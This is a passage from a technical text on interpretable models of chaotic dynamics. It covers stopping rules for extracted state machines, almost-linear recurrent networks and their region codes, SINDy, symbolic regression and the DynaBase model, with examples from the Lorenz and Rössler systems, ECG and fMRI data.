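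A better stopping rule depends on what the machine is for. If we want the right statistics, we can compare successive machines by their cross-entropy on a new recording, letting each machine read only past symbols, and stop when the reduction in cross-entropy no longer justifies the extra probabilities. At a = 4, going from two states to three adds one probability, which increases the penalty introduced earlier by about 8.3 bits for 100,000 symbols but doesn't reduce the cross-entropy, so the rule selects the two-state machine. The rule can also stop too early, because some splits become useful only after a later split. Jacobsson similarly says that the value of a split may not be clear until after it has been tried. Running a few more iterations and keeping the machine with the best score is therefore safer.

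For forecasts from a known network state, we can stop refining once the machine tracks the network for as long as we need. Predicting ten symbols with certainty at a = 4 requires 144 machine states. Predicting twenty would require 17,711, which leaves fewer than six recorded values per state on average in a recording of 100,000. The lack of data is then a reason to stop, however far ahead we want to forecast. As a simple safeguard, we can reject any split that would leave a region with fewer than a set minimum of recorded values.

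Determinism matters less if the aim is to verify the network. CrySSMEx rebuilds the machine from all the recorded transitions at every iteration, so every machine, including the first, allows every recorded run. Early machines also allow many runs that the network never produces, and refinement removes some of these. We can therefore stop once the machine no longer allows the behaviour we want to rule out, although this rules it out only for the recorded runs.

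Someone who wants to understand a network may learn most from the early machines. Frank and Jacobsson used the seven-state machine from the second iteration to explain why the network with shuffled weights failed to predict the end of certain sentences. The network usually predicted the end correctly only from one machine state, which it could enter only after a female noun. In the sentences where it failed, the noun before the last verb was always male. The final machine has 190 states and describes the recorded behaviour completely, but this explanation would be much harder to find in it.

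## Rules that keep a continuous state

A finite-state machine needs more states to forecast further ahead, because each state discards the network's exact position within a region. The alternative is to keep the real numbers and describe how they change with a short list of rules. The tent map, for example, needs only two rules, one for each side of its fold. Such a list can itself be chaotic, so it can follow an orbit for longer without extra rules. The more precisely we know the starting state and the coefficients, the longer the forecast stays accurate.

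### One linear rule per region

Linear rules are the easiest kind to analyse. Each one multiplies the state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, and the eigenvalues of the matrix show how fast differences between states grow or shrink. A single linear rule can't produce chaos, because any difference that grows under it keeps growing and carries the orbit to infinity. Two linear rules can produce chaos if the orbit keeps switching between them.

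Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, train recurrent networks that use as few of these switches as possible. An almost-linear network has M units, of which only P are rectified, usually far fewer than M. Its state map is

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + W·Φ(h(t−1)) + b.

The diagonal matrix A holds each unit's effect on itself, W holds the connections between units, and b is a constant vector. The function Φ leaves the M − P linear units unchanged and replaces the value v of each rectified unit with max(0, v).

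Each rectified unit is either positive or not, which gives 2ᴾ possible combinations and divides the state space into 2ᴾ regions. Within a region, Φ only sets certain components to zero, so we can replace it with a diagonal matrix D that has a 0 for each rectified unit that is not positive and a 1 for every other unit. The state map then becomes a linear rule:

h(t) = (A + W·D)·h(t−1) + b.

Neighbouring rules give the same result on the boundary between their regions, so the motion doesn't jump there. Earlier piecewise-linear networks rectified every unit, which gives about a million regions for 20 units. Rectifying only two units gives four regions, however many linear units we add.

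The first few units also serve as the network's predictions of the data. During training, Brenner and colleagues overwrite these units with the true values at regular intervals, every 16 steps for the Lorenz system. This stops the network's orbit from drifting away from its target. Tani and Fukumura cut their data into short windows because of the same problem. After training, the network runs without being corrected by the data.

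### A network with one unit

The smallest example has one unit, which is rectified:

h(t) = 2·h(t−1) − 4·max(0, h(t−1)) + ½.

| Region | Present state | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| L | h ≤ 0 | 2h + ½ |
| R | h > 0 | −2h + ½ |

This is the tent map with h = θ − ½, and therefore the logistic map at a = 4 in another variable. The logistic map's starting value of 0.3 corresponds to h = −0.131. From there the network's state moves to 0.238, 0.024, 0.452, −0.404 and so on, and the regions it visits give the sequence LRRRLLLRLRL, the same left/right symbols as before.

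Finding cycles now takes only linear algebra. For a cycle that alternates between L and R, we apply the first rule and then the second, which takes h to −4h − ½. Setting this equal to h gives h = −0.1, and the next state is 0.3. The cycle exists because −0.1 lies in L and 0.3 lies in R. (The corresponding cycle in the logistic map visits 0.345 and 0.905.) We can test every word of length k this way, but the number of words grows quickly with the number of regions. With ten rectified units, a search for three-step cycles checks about a billion words if we try every region, but only 27 if the orbit visits three regions and we try only those.

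Unlike a typical grid or set of clusters, the code also puts a boundary at every fold of the network's state map, which is where boundaries belong. A linear rule can stretch the state space but not fold it, so a continuous piecewise-linear map can fold only where two regions meet.

### The transition graph

To turn the regions into a graph, Brenner and colleagues run the trained network for 100,000 steps, discard the first 1,000 and record the region at each remaining step. Each region visited becomes a node, and an arrow joins two nodes if the orbit ever goes from one region to the other in a single step. For the one-unit network, the graph has two nodes and all four possible arrows, so it allows every sequence of L and R, and all of them occur.

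The match isn't always exact. If we reduce the slopes from 2 and −2 to 1.5 and −1.5, and the constant from ½ to ¼, the orbit settles between −0.125 and 0.25. The graph then has arrows from L to R, from R to L, and from R to itself, so it allows the word LRRL. The network never produces this word, because the value after LR is at most 0.156 and would have to exceed 0.167 for the next value to fall in L. The graph has a topological entropy of 0.694 bits per symbol, while the network's is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585.

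The graph is too permissive here because it records only pairs of successive regions, and these two regions don't form a Markov partition. Brenner and colleagues don't claim that their regions form one in general. They would prefer a Markov partition but note that it might have to be too fine to be useful.

### Symbols and types of orbit

Brenner and colleagues prove three theorems about the region code. They assume that no region's matrix has an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1 and that orbits do not go off to infinity. They consider only future symbols and ignore states that lie exactly on a boundary.

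- An orbit converges to a fixed point if and only if its symbol sequence eventually repeats a single symbol forever.
- An orbit converges to a cycle of p states if and only if its symbol sequence eventually repeats with period p.
- An orbit never settles into a cycle if and only if its symbol sequence never becomes periodic.

The first theorem holds because an orbit that stays in one region follows one linear rule. If the orbit differed from the rule's fixed point in a growing direction, the difference would grow without limit, but we have assumed that the orbit stays bounded. Differences in all the other directions shrink, so the orbit converges to the fixed point. The argument for cycles is the same, with p successive rules combined into one.

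However, the second theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption, because the combined rule can have an eigenvalue of magnitude 1 even if none of the separate rules does. For example, suppose a one-unit network sends h to ½h + 1 in L and to −2h + 1 in R. From −0.3 it goes to 0.85, −0.7, 0.65 and back to −0.3. The orbit has period four, but its symbols, LRLR, have period two. This happens because the two slopes multiply to exactly −1, and the slightest change to either one would prevent it. Such a case is very unlikely in a trained network, so the theorem is still a good guide in practice.

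Brenner and colleagues say that, loosely speaking, the third theorem matches chaos to chaos. The theorem is about orbits that never become periodic, which need not be chaotic, as in the example of the rotating point. To show that a network is chaotic, we still have to estimate its Lyapunov exponent. A finite run also can't prove that a symbol sequence will never repeat.

### The Lorenz and Rössler systems

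Brenner and colleagues first trained networks with 20 units on data from the Lorenz and Rössler systems. They increased the number of rectified units until the match with the data stopped improving much. One was enough for Rössler and two for Lorenz. With only one rectified unit, adding linear units did not help on the Lorenz data. Penalizing rectified units during training also led to two.

The Rössler network has two regions. In the first, the orbit spirals outwards from an unstable point until it crosses into the second, where it makes about half a turn and returns. The Lorenz network uses three of its four regions. Two of them contain unstable spiral points, one for each loop. The third lies between them and contains a saddle point, which attracts in some directions and repels in others. From there the orbit can enter either loop. Training on data alone produced the same structure that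 Amaral, Letellier and Aguirre had built by hand in their piecewise-linear models in 2006.

Across 20 training runs, the transition graphs were identical, the regions covered almost the same parts of the attractor, and the fixed points and largest eigenvalues agreed closely. When Brenner and colleagues trained piecewise-linear networks with every unit rectified, however, the regions varied strongly from run to run.

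These small networks capture the overall structure of the attractor but not its exact shape or timing. Brenner and colleagues matched the Rössler system closely with a network of 30 units, ten of them rectified, which gave a state-space divergence of 0.08 and a Hellinger distance between power spectra of 0.06. Even with ten rectified units, the orbit visits only a small part of the state space. In a 20-unit network trained on the Rössler system, it visited 45 of the 1,024 regions, and four of these covered 80 per cent of the data. Most of the regions in the larger model describe the system's brief excursions away from the plane, where its equations are most nonlinear.

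All of these scores measure accuracy. The linear rules have perfect fidelity because they are the network's own equations, written out region by region. The scores may slightly overstate accuracy because Brenner and colleagues kept whichever version from each training run had the lowest state-space divergence.

### Heartbeats and brain scans

The first of their two main empirical tests used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They trained on about 143 seconds of it and combined each value with earlier ones to make five variables. A network with 100 units, two of them rectified, reproduced the heartbeat pattern with three regions. One covers the rising parts of the signal, another the falling parts, and the third the Q wave, a small dip just before the main spike. The largest eigenvalue is about 1.34 in the Q-wave region and 1.02 in the other two, so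 the fastest stretching happens at the Q wave. All successful training runs gave the Q wave its own region.

The network's largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.96 per second, compared with an estimate of 2.19 for the real signal. At the network's rate, a 1 per cent error grows to the size of the whole signal in about 2.3 seconds, so even perfect rules could forecast only a few heartbeats.

In a comparison of eight methods on ECG data, almost-linear networks had the best median state-space divergence, but their score of 3.0 is not a close match to the real signal. At that score, the network's share of time in a cell of state space was only about a twentieth of the real signal's, on a geometric average over the data. Cells that the network never visited may account for much of this gap.

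The other test used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each person's recording had 20 variables but only 360 time points. Three rectified units often gave a reasonable match, and for one person the network used all eight regions. The network's most visited region has a "virtual" fixed point, meaning the fixed point of the region's rule lies outside the region. The orbit heads towards this point but crosses into the next region before reaching it. There, an unstable spiral eventually sends the orbit back.

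Brenner and colleagues also compared regions with the task each person was doing. Using four regions, they could identify the task stage correctly at 78 per cent of time points. This is weaker evidence for a readable code than it may seem, because they trained the rectified units to predict the task stage as well as the brain signal, and chose the assignment of regions to stages that fitted best. With only two rectified units, the network also had trouble generating the long-term activity on its own, so they reset it to the data every seven steps.

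### What the graph leaves out

The graph for the Rössler network shows how much of the dynamics the regions alone can leave out. Each of its two regions leads to itself and to the other, so the graph allows every sequence of two symbols and has a topological entropy of 1 bit per step. It is the same graph as for the first one-unit network, and would fit a series of coin flips equally well. The real system takes roughly 70 steps to complete a turn at the time step that Brenner and colleagues used. Its successive peaks follow a one-humped map, like the logistic map, so it produces at most about one bit per turn, or 0.014 bits per step.

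Most of the difference is due to timing. The graph shows that the orbit can stay in a region or leave it, but not how long it stays. Brenner and colleagues also count how often each transition occurs, which turns the graph into a stochastic machine. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) suggests similar uses for the region code, such as measuring the time spent in each region and the rate of switching. These figures improve the statistics but don't restore the timing. Suppose the orbit always spent 35 steps in the second region before returning. A two-state machine with the same average would sometimes leave after a single step, and about 13 per cent of its stays would last more than 70 steps.

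The graph also can't show which arrow the orbit will follow when several leave a region, because that depends on the exact network state. But it does show which regions the orbit never moved between directly in the recorded run. For the Lorenz network, these missing transitions show that the central region connects the two loops.

To predict the next region, we need both the linear rules and the network state. There are few rules, but each one for the Lorenz network contains a 20 × 20 matrix, and nobody could understand the system by reading 400 numbers. The fixed points and eigenvalues are easier to interpret because they show where the orbit spirals, where it turns away and how fast.

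The method also depends on a network designed to be readable. An ordinary rectified network with 100 units can have up to 10³⁰ regions, and a network with tanh units has no linear regions. We could train an almost-linear network to imitate an existing network, but its rules would only approximate the original network, and we would have to test their fidelity. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) instead addresses how to reduce piecewise-linear dynamics that a model has already learned.

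### Discovered equations

Another way to keep a continuous state is to look for an equation. The Lorenz system has three variables and seven terms:

dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz.

Sparse regression recovers equations like these from data. The user supplies a library of candidate terms, such as x, xy and z², and the method fits a coefficient to each and removes the terms that contribute little. The best-known version is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016. Brenner and colleagues compared SINDy's published scores with those of their own networks. In the table, the first number is the state-space divergence and the second is the Hellinger distance between power spectra; lower is better for both.

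| Data | Almost-linear network | SINDy |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, 3 variables | 0.34 / 0.081 | 0.24 / 0.091 |
| Lorenz-96, 20 variables | 1.64 / 0.089 | 1.59 / 0.06 |
| ECG | 3.0 / 0.29 | diverged |
| Electrical brain activity, 64 channels | 2.6 / 0.14 | diverged |

SINDy does well on the two Lorenz systems, whose equations contain only constants, single variables and products of two variables. No such short equation is known for the heart or brain recordings, and the solutions of the equations SINDy found for them diverged to infinity. Sparse regression is therefore a good choice when we have reason to believe the right terms are in the library.

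In *Learning Interpretable Network Dynamics via Universal Neural Symbolic Regression*, Hu, Cui and Yang (2024) extract equations from trained neural networks, which avoids having to choose a library. They study systems of many connected nodes. One neural network learns how each node changes by itself, and another learns how its neighbours affect it. A transformer pretrained on hundreds of millions of equations then proposes formulas that match the inputs and outputs of these networks.

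On connected Lorenz systems, the method found very similar equations from three different choices of starting values. The predicted orbits stayed close to the true ones for about 1,000 steps before separating. On connected Rössler systems, the extracted equation also gave the right sequence of behaviours as one parameter changed: a simple cycle, two period doublings, chaos, a cycle of period three, and chaos again. This is stronger evidence than a good fit at one setting, because an equation with the wrong form would be unlikely to reproduce the whole sequence.

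Small coefficient errors limit how long any such equation can track an orbit. Suppose we recover the logistic map with a = 3.999 instead of 4, an error of one part in 4,000. Starting from exactly 0.3, both versions give the same left/right symbols for steps 0 to 10, but at step 11 the true value is 0.166 and ours is 0.750. Coefficient errors usually affect the long-run statistics much less, but not always. The logistic map is chaotic at a = 3.82 but settles into a three-step cycle at a = 3.84, so an error of half a per cent can remove the chaos.

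An equation that is easy to read can still be hard to analyse. Lorenz published his equations in 1963, but nobody proved that they have a chaotic attractor until Warwick Tucker did in 1999. Piecewise-linear rules are longer, but we can find their fixed points and cycles by solving linear equations. An equation is usually better for learning which variables affect each other, while the almost-linear network is better for seeing how the orbit stretches and folds.

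### A single rule and a recording

In July 2026, Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, reduced the rules much further. They started from DynaMix, a model that combines several almost-linear networks and has about 10,000 parameters. Given a recording of a system it has never seen, DynaMix continues the recording without further training, which is known as zero-shot reconstruction. They removed or simplified its parts one at a time until they reached a model with two parameters, called DynaBase. One natural condition reduces these to one: if the current state is exactly a recorded state, the model should move to the state that followed it in the recording. The rule is then

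z(t+1) = c′ + α·(z(t) − c),

where z is the current state, c the nearest recorded state and c′ the one that came after c. In words, the model does what the nearest recorded state did and multiplies its distance from the recording by α.

If α = 0, the model immediately starts copying the recording, so it always ends in a cycle. If α is between 0 and 1, the model's distance from the recording never increases. If α is above 1, small differences grow, and the motion is chaotic as long as it stays bounded, which depends on the recording.

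Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with the recording −1, 1, −1. Negative states are nearest to −1 and positive states to 1, so there are two regions with one linear rule each. At α = 2, the rule is 2z + 3 for negative states and 2z − 3 for positive ones. Between −3 and 3, these rules are exactly the doubling map from the earlier discussion of codes, written in another variable. Unlike an almost-linear network, DynaBase can have a map that jumps at the boundary between two regions.

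They tested the model on 54 chaotic systems, using recordings of 2,000 steps, and chose its parameters in two ways. When they minimised the error of the next step, α was mostly below 1, so the model tended towards cycles instead of chaos. When they minimised the long-run state-space divergence, the median α was about 1.01. The second method scored better on that divergence, as expected, but the two did not differ significantly in spectral distance or ten-step forecasts. The Lyapunov exponents are a more independent test. The model's exponents correlated with the true ones at about 0.90 after long-run fitting, but only 0.18 after one-step fitting, so a low one-step error is poor evidence that a model has learned the chaotic dynamics.

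A fixed α of 1.006, estimated from a separate set of systems, performed about as well on the test systems as models trained on each one. Since every region has the same α, small differences between states in the same region grow at a rate of ln α per step. At α = 1.01, they double about every 70 steps. For comparison, the Lorenz system with a time step of 0.01 has an exponent of about 0.009 per step, which corresponds to an α of 1.009.

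The good scores don't show that DynaMix itself works this way, because they compare each model with the true systems, not with the other model. DynaBase also stretches small differences equally in every direction within a region, while the Lorenz system stretches them in one direction and strongly contracts them in another.

DynaBase is also less compact than its parameter count suggests, because it has to keep the whole recording. For a system with three variables, a recording of 2,000 steps contains 6,000 numbers and gives up to 1,999 regions, each with its own linear rule. The fitted α is almost the same for all 54 systems, so the information that distinguishes them is in the recordings, which DynaBase uses without summarising them.
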